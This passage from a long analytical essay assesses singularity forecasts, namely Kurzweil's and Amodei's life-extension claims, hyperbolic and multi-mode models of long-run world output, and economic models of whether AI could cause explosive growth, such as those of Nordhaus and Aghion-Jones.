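| 2006 | Radical life extension by about 2026 | 0.2 years | Missed |
| 2016 | Escape velocity around 2029 | 0.05 years | Open |
| 2024 | Escape velocity by 2029, for the diligent | −0.01 years | Open |
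| 2025 and 2026 | Escape velocity around 2032 | 0.20 years | Open |

The yearly gains in the table show that the 2001 forecast failed. The 2006 forecast is due about now. The phrase "a couple of decades" gives Kurzweil a little more time, but nothing on the market comes close to radical life extension. He also claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024. The chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* observes that this doesn't seem to have happened.

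It is too early to judge either of Kurzweil's dates for longevity escape velocity, 2029 and 2032. He kept to 2029 for at least eight years, so his date hasn't always receded as time passed, but he then moved it to 2032 within 19 months.

His estimates of current progress are a bigger problem for his argument. In 2001 he put the annual gain in life expectancy at almost six months, and in 2024, according to TIME, he put it at roughly four. The News International gives his 2026 figure as five. If the gain were growing exponentially toward twelve months a year, it should have risen a lot in 25 years. By his own account it hasn't risen, and the life tables show much smaller gains than his estimates.

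### From computing to medicine

Kurzweil argued in 2006 that biology had joined the technologies whose power doubles every year. Scientists had needed 15 years to sequence HIV but only 31 days to sequence the SARS virus. They were also learning to switch genes off and to insert new ones, so he thought they would soon be able to reprogram the processes behind disease and ageing.

He now gives AI the main role. The News International quotes him as saying that computers will "generate millions of possibilities and test them all", and that trials will use "simulated humans" by 2030. Tests that take years would then take weeks or months. He told Hochman that nanorobots would follow in the 2030s, and that they would destroy pathogens, clear away clots and tumours, correct errors in DNA and reverse ageing. As an early example, he cites a device the size of a blood cell that cured type 1 diabetes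 in rats by releasing insulin through tiny pores.

Assuming that medical progress will speed up as fast as computing gives roughly the date of 2032. The yearly gain in life expectancy has to grow about 16-fold, or four doublings. At Kurzweil's 16 months per doubling, that takes a little over five years, so starting from the end of 2026 it would happen in early 2032. (He doesn't present the calculation this way.) But medical progress hasn't kept pace with computing so far. By his figures, computing became thousands of times cheaper after 2005, yet Japanese women's yearly gains shrank.

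Kurzweil could reply that AI has only recently become good enough to matter. His best example is AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He told Science Friday that people had worked out about 170,000 protein shapes, and that AlphaFold 2 then covered 200 million. This was a huge speed-up, but the system learned from shapes that people had already measured. A simulated human would need similar data on how people's bodies respond to treatments for ageing, and nobody has records of people who took a drug that added decades to their lives. Simulations could still save time by ruling out many bad drugs early, but Kurzweil most needs them to predict something that has never happened, and they are least reliable at that.

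His expectations for lifespan also depend on what the treatments do. *Reinventing humanity* forecast that society would feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020. It cites an estimate by the nanomedicine researcher Robert Freitas that eliminating half of all medically preventable conditions would extend life expectancy by 150 years. But if the risk of death keeps doubling every eight years of age, halving all death rates adds only eight years, and adding 150 would take a 440,000-fold cut. Freitas's figure is possible only if the treatments also stop the risk of death from rising with age, so curing many separate diseases wouldn't be enough.

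### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more limited case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He guesses that it could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as fast as people do. Biologists would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

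He lists a doubling of human lifespan to 150 among the results. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so he considers another doubling "on trend" for a century's worth of progress. He adds that some drugs lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25–50% and that some turtles live 200 years. He thinks people might reach escape velocity only after lifespan reaches 150, and he warns that biology may not allow it. He repeated the argument at Davos in January 2025 and said that a doubling within five to ten years was "not at all crazy", according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025).

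The argument's weak step is its claim about the trend. The rise in life expectancy from 40 to 75 can be read as a doubling or as a gain of 35 years, and two data points aren't enough to tell which will repeat. Another doubling would give 150, while another 35 years would give 110. The long record of the leading countries favours the lower figure. Life expectancy there has risen in a straight line by 24 years a century, and another century at that rate would take Japanese women to about 112. So even if AI compressed a century of medical progress into ten years, the historical trend would lead to a lifespan of about 110.

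Amodei admits that slowing ageing is very different from preventing children's deaths, which produced much of the earlier gain, but argues that smooth trends always consist of very different parts and that scientists would probably find some way to continue this one. Kurzweil says much the same about computing. The general point is fair, but it supports continuing the trend in the data, which for lifespan is linear.

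Amodei is more careful than Kurzweil about what could slow AI down. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Good data are scarce, and the body is so complex that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one part. Clinical trials add delay. For these reasons he is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to his essay, argues that even his slower schedule requires much faster experiments and better data. The reply considers only research on cells.

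Amodei is less worried about clinical trials. He thinks they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. Something that works very well can be approved quickly, as the Covid vaccines were in nine months. But the vaccine trials could finish quickly because many unvaccinated people caught Covid within months. Ageing takes decades, and he concedes that people might double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he considers without yet knowing it.

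### Treatments now in testing

Researchers have long disagreed about how much life extension is possible. In 2004, de Grey reported that the biologist David Sinclair and several other leading gerontologists expected medicine to extend human lifespan modestly, perhaps by 30%. The surgeon Sherwin Nuland, who profiled de Grey for MIT Technology Review, found him brilliant but was not persuaded. Even Olshansky thinks treatments for ageing itself might break his limit, so his disagreement with Kurzweil is partly about whether such treatments exist yet.

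Gefen reports that most anti-ageing treatments are still being tested in cells, animals or preliminary human research, and that many target a specific disease of old age instead of ageing in general. One of the most ambitious comes from Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, which planned the first human trial of partial cellular reprogramming for 2026. Four genes, known as the Yamanaka factors, can return an adult cell to an embryonic state. The company uses a virus to deliver three of them to the eye, leaving out c-Myc, which can promote cancer. It hopes to make damaged nerve cells work like younger ones while keeping them nerve cells.

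Sinclair has restored sight in mice with damaged optic nerves, and the trial is for people with glaucoma or NAION, a sudden loss of blood supply to the optic nerve. If the trial works, it will be good evidence that reprogramming can repair one human tissue, but it won't show that reprogramming can safely treat the whole body or lengthen life. Another company, NewLimit, is at an even earlier stage. It has announced a prototype drug that restores youthful function to some human cells.

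Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by about 20 millilitres on a placebo. The trial was small, but it is evidence that AI can help find useful drugs. It is much weaker evidence for escape velocity, because even a complete cure for this disease would hardly change national life expectancy.

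### What a trial could show by 2032

A lung trial can produce a result in 12 weeks because researchers measure breathing directly. The most direct measure for lifespan is how many people die, and detecting a small improvement takes an enormous trial. A treatment that adds one year of life cuts death rates by about 8.3%. Researchers need to observe about 4,200 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual standard of significance, which means following roughly 66,000 people aged 70 for five years. At escape velocity, medicine would have to deliver another gain of about this size every year.

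A very powerful treatment would be easier to test. Suppose a drug makes people of 60 as unlikely to die as people of 30. In a trial with 10,000 participants, half of them treated, about 24 of the untreated group would die in the first year, compared with about two of the treated group. Researchers would soon know that the drug had a large effect, but not how long it would last. The drug might stop working after ten years, or cause cancers that take fifteen years to appear, so the first year's results could not show that patients would live 30 years longer.

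Amodei's answer is to find reliable biomarkers of ageing, measurements such as blood tests that would greatly speed up research by showing within months whether a treatment was working. But a drug can improve a biomarker without extending life, so researchers first have to check that people whose biomarkers improve also live longer, which takes years for a new kind of treatment.

National life tables for the few years after 2032 will show whether whole populations reached escape velocity by Kurzweil's date, because death rates among older people would have to be falling by about 8% a year. But Kurzweil told an audience at MIT that the gains will start with the people who are most diligent about their health. Such a small group would barely affect a national table, and its members would probably have lived longer than average anyway. To test this version of the forecast, researchers would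 have to compare them with equally careful people who didn't get the new treatments.

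## World output over the long run

As with lifespan, more than one trend fits the history of income. In the richest countries, income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Growth in world output (the world's population multiplied by average income) rose from a few thousandths of a percent a year in the millennia after 10,000 BCE to 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. Researchers have read this history as a steady exponential, a series of ever faster exponentials, or a hyperbola. These trends give very different values for 2045.

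### A steady 2%

At 2% a year, income doubles every 35 years. Economists usually explain this growth with Robert Solow's model from the 1950s. Workers, machines and technology produce output, and people invest part of the output in more machines. Each extra machine adds less than the one before, so in the long run income per person grows only as fast as technology. Solow assumed that technology improves at a constant rate, so his model can't explain why growth has been steady.

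Models that do try to explain it run into a difficulty. Suppose technology $x$ improves according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.02\,x^p.$$

If $p$ is exactly 1, growth stays at 2% forever. If $p$ is 1.1, the formula's value becomes infinite after 500 years, and if $p$ is 0.9, growth falls to 1% over the same period. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, found in a report that most models of this kind need some parameter to have one exact value, usually for no good reason. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, adds that micro-level observations don't support the value these models need.

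Open Philanthropy thinks the most likely explanation for the steady 2% growth in income is that new ideas get harder to find, but exponential growth in the number of researchers has made up for it. As population growth slows this century, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly, and income growth should then fall below 2%.

The curve may not be exponential. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. The yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If productivity rises by 1% this year and keeps rising by the same amount, it will double in 100 years, compared with about 70 years if growth is exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that professional forecasts also fit the additive pattern better.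 The two patterns are hard to tell apart over a few decades, which is one reason economists could use the exponential for so long.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity, treats history as a sequence of exponentials. In the simplest version of Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, world output is a sum,

$$W(t) = c_1 2^{t/D_1} + c_2 2^{t/D_2} + c_3 2^{t/D_3} + \dots,$$

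where each $D$ is the doubling time of one way of life. A faster mode starts out tiny, grows at its own constant rate, and eventually outgrows the rest. Farming, for example, spread for several thousand years before it dominated the world economy.

Hanson prefers a version that lets two modes $x$ and $y$ blend as $(x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$. With $a = 1$ this is the plain sum. A larger $a$ makes the switch more abrupt, and an $a$ near zero spreads it over a long period. His best fit has three modes:

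| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. In the model, this differs from 6.3 years because the transition from farming to industry is very gradual, with $a = 0.094$.

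To estimate how fast the next growth mode will be, Hanson assumes that it will speed up growth by as much as earlier modes did. Industry grew about 150 times as fast as farming, and farming about 240 times as fast as foraging. He also compares foraging with the earlier growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these three ratios gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At two weeks, output would rise 67 million-fold in a year. The timing is much vaguer, with sample dates from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120.

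Three ratios are a tiny sample, and their agreement depends on how the modes blend. A plain sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, and gives a next doubling time from under three weeks to four years. It also did better in Hanson's hindcast. Fitted to data up to 1900, the sum predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000, and the blended version predicted 22-fold. Output in his data actually grew 37-fold.

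Growth since then also fits the sum better than the blended version, which is the one that predicts doubling every two weeks. The blended version implies that output grew about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and the sum implies 2.4-fold. Output actually doubled, or grew about 2.3-fold with the allowance for new and better goods that Hanson's data include.

Hanson defends his forecast by arguing that foragers and farmers would have found the growth mode that followed theirs just as fantastic. That is a good reason not to reject the forecast merely for sounding absurd, but it isn't evidence that another mode is coming.

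### Kremer on people and ideas

Hanson's equation contains no cause for a new mode, though he suggests that each may need an economy of a certain size. The hyperbola comes with a more definite mechanism. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that everyone can use an idea at once. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and technology $A$ grows at a rate proportional to population $N$:

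$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cN.$$

Kremer adds Malthus's assumption that better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones, because families grow until income is back near subsistence. If population is proportional to $A^m$, then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = mcN^2.$$

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, as in von Foerster's formula with $k = 1$.

The table applies this equation to Kremer's own population estimates, as listed by Charles Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, and DeLong (1998). The last column gives the date of infinite population that someone would have calculated from each period alone:

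| Period | Population at start (millions) | Growth per year | Implied date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 0.004% | 15,000 CE |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 | 0.06% | 560 BCE |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 | 0.12% | 420 CE |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% | 2790 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% | 2330 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 | 0.21% | 2110 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 | 0.5% | 2000 |
| 1850–1950 | 1,200 | 0.7% | 2040 |
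| 1950–2000 | 2,500 | 1.8% | 2040 |

Over the whole table, population rose about 600-fold and its growth rate about 400-fold, which is close to what Kremer's equation requires. But the equation fits the individual intervals badly. In the first millennium CE, population grew only about a third as fast as in the millennium before, although there were more than three times as many people.

This also counts against the claim in Alexander's essay on 1960 that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a medieval economist could have extended the trend in world output and found that it reached infinity in the early twenty-first century. Output in those times depended almost entirely on population, and on these figures the Egyptian would have expected infinity in about 560 BCE and the Roman in about 420 CE. The projected dates settle near our own century only for projections made after 1750.

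Kremer also has evidence that doesn't depend on the shape of this curve. Among societies that had no contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. There were few such societies, and the larger ones also had more land and more kinds of plants and animals, so the comparison supports his mechanism but is of little use for predicting the date of a singularity.

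### Roodman's random histories

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) applies the feedback to world output and explains it with an example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double each of these inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can therefore invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. A generation later, output reaches 1,764. If technology never improved, output would only double each generation, from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8.

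Roodman's growth equation is roughly

$$\text{growth rate} = sY^B + \delta + \text{random shock},$$

where $Y$ is world output, $s$ measures investment and $\delta$ allows for decay. The exponent $B$ decides what kind of curve results. It is 0 for an exponential and 1 in Kremer's model, and without shocks or decay any value above 0 gives a finite-time singularity. Roodman estimates it at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

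The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Because they feed into later growth, the model produces a range of possible histories, some of which take off thousands of years before others. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance of never reaching it is about 1 in $10^{69}$. Roodman had hoped that the randomness would make infinite output merely possible rather than almost certain. The 1 in $10^{69}$ figure holds only if the model is right, so it doesn't measure how likely an explosion is.

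Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. In a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to data before a given date and compared its forecast with what came next. Output was at the 95th percentile of the forecast in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913, but at every date since 1990 it has been at a low percentile. The model failed to predict the Industrial Revolution and then predicted too much acceleration after it.

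The problem is easiest to see in the growth rate. Without shocks or decay, a hyperbola with $B = 0.55$ that becomes infinite in 2047 has a growth rate of

$$\frac{1}{0.55 \times \text{years left}}.$$

Roodman's line implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and almost 9% in 2026, while the world economy has been growing at 3–4% a year. The line passes close to the actual level of output in 2019, but its slope there is nearly twice what it should be. Similarly, the 1960 population formula gave the right total for 1993 but the wrong growth rate.

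Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable and might explode or collapse, not as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off and then crashed to zero. His interpretation is reasonable, but it means the model no longer predicts a precise date for a singularity.

### Income per person

Hanson's and Roodman's curves describe total output, which for most of history grew because population did, so they don't directly apply to the average person's income. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), also fits his model to world income per person. In that fit, the median simulated history reaches infinite income by 6600 BCE. Roodman had warned that the model suits this measure less well because it can't reproduce thousands of years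 near subsistence followed by a sudden rise.

Sibani and Rasmussen (2020), in *Human wealth evolution*, have a model built for income per person. They assume that wealth $w$ grows almost exponentially on a clock that counts human interactions, and that this clock runs faster as societies get richer and spend more on roads, printing and telephones:

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} = \alpha w + \beta, \qquad \frac{d\tau}{dt} = \gamma w.$$

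Combining the two, and absorbing $\gamma$ into the other constants, gives $dw/dt = \alpha w^2 + \beta w$. Hutter uses the same device for machines whose progress is steady in their own time but hyperbolic in ours. When the equation is fitted to about eight centuries of data, its solution becomes infinite in 2023 for Sweden, 2026 for the United Kingdom and 2045 for France.

Sweden's singularity date has passed, and Britain's is this year. The curve stopped matching the data long before then. When $\beta$ is very small, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left before the singularity, so the British formula gives growth of 2% in 1976, 4% in 2001 and 10% in 2016. The fit could still look good because only about one in fifteen data points comes from the last fifty years.

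Sibani and Rasmussen argue that people could have predicted the singularity more than a century ago, since shortened series give similar dates. But this holds only for Britain, where data up to 1750 are enough, while the French and Swedish series have to run to 1950 or later. Sibani and Rasmussen interpret the singularity as the end of one epoch and the start of another, but their equation does not describe the new one.

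### How far back the data go

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so it has to be estimated. Roodman multiplies rough population estimates by an assumed income per person, starting from $400 a year in 10,000 BCE, and fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population. DeLong instead takes the relationship between income and population growth from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and projects it back a million years.

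The methods can disagree even about whether income per person rose or fell. DeLong's has it rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated a fall from $467 to $453. These differences are small beside the changes in population, so the ancient part of an output curve mostly reflects population. The studies are also not independent. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rise roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, using output figures from DeLong, who took his population figures from Kremer.

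Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concludes that there is "very little empirical support" for a long-standing hyperbolic growth trend. He thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well. In the discussion below his essay, he reports that population data up to 1700 give an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth.

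The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied there that growth must have sped up well before 1700. Population grew about fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At that rate it would have grown 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before year 1, and nobody thinks it did. On Kremer's figures it grew about 43-fold.

Christiano's argument depends heavily on the population in year 1, and he accepts that an error there would weaken it. In the database Roodman uses for his error margins, the uncertainty for that year is 75% either way. If the true figure was 300 million instead of 170 million, population grew faster before year 1 than between then and 1500. Roodman tested his result by raising or lowering all the old figures together, according to their uncertainty, and the median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. Because the figures all moved in the same direction, this doesn't test whether the curve has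 the wrong shape.

Roodman points out in the same discussion that even the series of exponentials may end in a finite-time singularity. A growth mode that doubles output every two weeks and lasts for nine doublings would end after 18 weeks, and a successor 150 times as fast would last less than a day. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the sequence first. Garfinkel's reading, a single transition, gives the least reason to expect another acceleration, and the data are too poor to rule that reading out. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, part of a series that relies on the feedback between people and ideas, likewise calls the fit with accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous.

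### The slowdown after 1960

The evidence that growth stopped accelerating is much better, because it comes from modern statistics. Alexander's essay plots how long the world economy took to double at different dates. The doubling time falls for thousands of years and then stops falling around 1960. One reader objected that the chart counts years before 2020 on a logarithmic axis, and that counting back from 2050 or 2100 instead lets a straight line pass close to the recent points. Alexander answered with a version by Christiano that has world output on the horizontal axis instead of the year and shows the same break. In Roodman's tests, output since 1960 has also landed lower and lower in the predicted range.

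Alexander attributes the end of accelerating growth to slower population growth, which broke the feedback loop between population and technology. Machines replaced much of the missing labour, but he notes that "tractors can't invent things". Growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating around 1900, soon after their birth rates began to fall. World growth kept rising for another half-century because more countries were industrialising and catching up.

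This explanation is probably right about the break in the feedback, but it is incomplete. The number of researchers kept growing exponentially for most of the twentieth century because rich countries employed more of their people in research. If the growth of technology were proportional to the number of people producing ideas, as Kremer assumed, income growth should have kept accelerating. Instead, income kept growing at about 2% a year, which suggests that ideas were also getting harder to find. If AI did restore the feedback, as Alexander suggests it might, the number of new researchers would have to grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

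### The trend to extend

A forecaster who assumes that trends continue must still choose which trend to extend. If she extends the 2% annual growth of the past century, she implies that the long acceleration before it is over. Extending the acceleration instead means treating the 2% growth as a pause, and on Hanson's and Roodman's views the present exponential does not continue. An AI boom that caused explosive growth, meaning growth in world output of more than 30% a year, would be a departure from the past century's trend but a return to the earlier acceleration.

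The choice has a large effect by 2045:

| Curve from 2026 | Growth per year | Multiple by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person, steady exponential | 2% | 1.5 |
| World output, steady exponential | 3% | 1.8 |
| World output, hyperbola restarting from 3% | 3%, rising to 4.4% | 2.0 |
| World output, hyperbola infinite in 2047 | 9%, rising steeply | about 70 |
| World output, explosive growth | 30% | 146 |

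Open Philanthropy gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future and to the acceleration over longer periods. It favours the steady trend in the near term because the data for it are recent and reliable. In the survey it cites, economists expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year on average until 2100, and each thought it 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. But the survey showed them growth rates only from 1900 onwards, which steered them towards the steady trend.

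A believer in the hyperbola should take the third row of the table most seriously. The world economy has left the curve that leads to 2047, and growth would have to triple immediately to return to it. If Roodman's feedback resumed today at its old strength, starting from 3% growth, the formula would give infinite output in about 2088. Output in 2045 would be only about 12% higher than if growth had stayed at 3%.

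## Economic models of AI and income growth

No technology of the past century has moved income growth in the leading countries far from 2% a year for long. Economists who model AI ask whether machines that can replace people would change this pattern. They largely agree on how growth could accelerate sharply, but not on how much of the economy machines would have to take over first.

### Machines that pay for more machines

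In a standard model, people and machines produce output together:

$$Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital (machines, buildings and software), $L$ is labour and $A$ is technology. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, doubling capital with the same number of workers raises output by only 32%. This is why growth in Solow's model fades unless technology keeps improving.

If machines could do all the work, labour would drop out and the formula would become $Y = AK$. Doubling the machines would double output, which would pay for twice as many new machines. If people invest a share $s$ of output and machines wear out at a rate $\delta$, then

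$$\text{growth rate} = sA - \delta.$$

Here $A$ is the yearly output from a dollar of capital, currently about 33 cents. If 25% of output is invested and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy would grow by 3.3% a year, roughly the current world rate. For growth to reach 30%, a dollar of machines would have to produce 140 cents a year, paying for itself in under nine months. Replacing every worker would therefore not be enough for explosive growth unless the machines also produced much more per dollar than capital does now.

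If machines produce goods without human labor and the level of technology, $A$, rises by a constant percentage each year, growth speeds up without limit, although output stays finite at every date. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), distinguish this from a finite-time singularity, in which output becomes infinite by a particular date. That can occur if machines do the research too.

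Whether it occurs depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Let $r$ be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. If machines do the research, effort can grow as fast as output. A 1% rise in output then pays for 1% more capital, which adds $\alpha$ percent to output, and for 1% more research, which adds $r$ percent. Growth accelerates if

$$\alpha + r > 1.$$

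Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy also uses this condition to explain past growth. Labour counted towards the sum as long as more output led to more people. That link broke in the late nineteenth century, and since then only capital and technology have counted. If $r$ is one third, they add up to 0.73, which is too little for growth to accelerate.

AI could raise the sum by letting capital take over people's tasks. If machines did half of what people do now, $\alpha$ would rise to 0.7 and the sum to 1.03, so the formula would have a finite-time singularity. If doubling research effort doubles the pace of discovery at any given level of technology, and ignoring wear and tear on machines, an economy growing at 3% would reach it in about 1,030 years, or about 130 years with everything automated. An explosion within decades would also require automation to raise the growth rate substantially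 at the start.

### When one task becomes free

These calculations assume that the economy can easily substitute what machines produce for what people produce. The main objection to explosive growth is that it often can't, so the tasks that improve least limit overall growth.

Suppose that output requires paperwork, $x$, which AI can do, and care, $y$, which only people can do:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 x^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + \tfrac12 y^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

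The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one task can replace the other. Both start at 100, and then AI improves the paperwork while care stays the same:

| Amount of paperwork | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output if $\sigma = 0.5$ | 100 | 182 | 198 | 200 |
| Output if $\sigma = 1$ | 100 | 316 | 1,000 | unlimited |
| Output if $\sigma = 2$ | 100 | 433 | 3,025 | unlimited |

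In the first row, free and unlimited paperwork only doubles output. If half the workers were clerks and they all moved into care, output could double again, to 400. After that, output would grow only as fast as care improved. Paperwork's share of spending would fall from 50% to 9% and then to 1%, so further progress in paperwork would add little to output. With $\sigma = 2$, its share would instead rise to 91% by the third column.

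Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He expects weak links to slow AI's effects without preventing them. If AI eventually automates almost all of them, he thinks growth could exceed 5% a year. (After finishing the article, Jones took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.)

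Even a partly automated economy could grow very fast. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can pass 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it does somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. The result surprised Epoch AI's researchers. It depends on how much the tasks AI doesn't do limit the output of those it does, which nobody has measured in an economy with that much automation.

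In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu also points out that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up, so people can build factories and houses fast enough for such growth. But those countries were copying existing technology, while the leading economies would have to invent new technology.

The other reply is that the ceiling in the table disappears once machines can do care work too. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for the next decade or two, and much weaker for a world in which machines can do everything.

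### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, who also compiled the long history of computing costs, turned the substitution condition into a set of tests. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, models an economy with labour and "information capital", whose productivity improves at a constant rate $h$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, information capital takes over production, and after some date $T$ the growth rate approaches

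$$h + s\frac{Y_T}{K_T}e^{h(t-T)}.$$

The second term rises exponentially, so output follows a double exponential. In his simulation, with $h$ at 10% a year and $\sigma$ at 1.25, growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. If $\sigma$ is below 1, growth in income per person falls to zero.

In the simulation, computing technology improves by 10% every year. This steady improvement makes income growth take off, so income departs from its earlier exponential trend. In this model, both exponential trends can continue indefinitely only if $\sigma$ equals 1.

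Nordhaus then looked for signs of the takeoff in American data:

| Test | Data | Result | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is $\sigma$ above 1? | Earlier studies and recent figures put it near 1 | Ambiguous | None |
| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Failed | None |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed | About 2100 |
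| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed | None |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, mainly software and other intellectual property | Passed | Over 100 years away |
| Do official figures hide fast growth? | No broad sign of it outside information technology up to 2014 | Failed | None |

The dates mark when growth reaches 20% a year in Nordhaus's simulation, which happens when capital receives 80% of all income. He got the 2100 date, give or take 20 years, by extending the recent rise in capital's share in a straight line, which he calls "a primitive exercise". The straight line also fits poorly with his model, in which the takeoff is not linear.

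The failed tests are good evidence that no takeoff was under way by 2014. They are weaker evidence about what happens by 2045, because national statistics change visibly only after much of the economy has changed. Under Moravec's equations, a forecaster might get little warning.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) comes closest to rerunning the six tests, keeping three of them and adding nine other indicators. In July 2026 it rated six of the twelve as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. Growth in output and productivity was still normal. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, which are closely related to the two tests that passed in 2017.

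Those two ratings overstate the change, because both shares have only continued their earlier rise. The lab compares each series with a range centred on its 2010 trend value, so a share that keeps rising at its old pace can eventually count as strong evidence.

The lab also dropped the test of capital relative to output because the ratio could move either way. In Nordhaus's formula, output per unit of capital rises as growth takes off, so the ratio falls. He tested capital adjusted for quality, which complicates the comparison, but a falling ratio seems a poor reason to rule out a takeoff.

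### Demand for cheaper computing

The Australian economist John Quiggin made a similar argument about demand in his 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*. He reissued the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*. Its new subtitle puts superhuman AI 20 years away, but his argument doesn't depend on that date.

If computing becomes 100 times cheaper, the effect on spending depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.8, people buy about 40 times as much computing and spend 60% less on it. If it is 1.2, they buy about 250 times as much and spend about two and a half times as much on it.

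In the first case, Quiggin expects computing to become almost free and its contribution to growth to shrink to nothing. In the second, more and more of the economy becomes digital and improves at the speed of computing. He gives communications as an example, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. Only an elasticity very close to 1 keeps the economy growing at its usual rate, and he calls this a knife-edge. (Even the second case wouldn't produce unlimited growth. Nordhaus shows that demand alone can raise growth only to the rate of the fastest sector.)

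Quiggin suggests why the elasticity might stay near 1. In problems like weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes exponentially more computation. As computing gets cheaper, results improve steadily, and people keep buying more computing without it dominating the economy.

In a comment on *Singularity review repost*, Quiggin's 2012 version, the economist JW Mason raised a problem with measuring the elasticity. Between 2001 and 2011, the dollar value of America's computers rose 3% while the official index of their quantity rose 133%, which implies an elasticity of 1.04. But statisticians had derived both the lower price and the higher quantity from the same estimate of improved quality, so the result had to be near 1. Over the same decade, the value of all business equipment and software rose 39%, so computers' share of it shrank.

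The AI boom has reversed that decline. According to the Stanford lab, information-processing equipment again makes up as large a share of business equipment as it did in the early 2000s. Spending on AI chips has risen much faster than their price-performance, which would imply an elasticity of about 4 if price alone explained the increase. But companies bought more chips mainly because AI had become more useful and they expected it to improve further, so this figure is weak evidence of how buyers respond to price.

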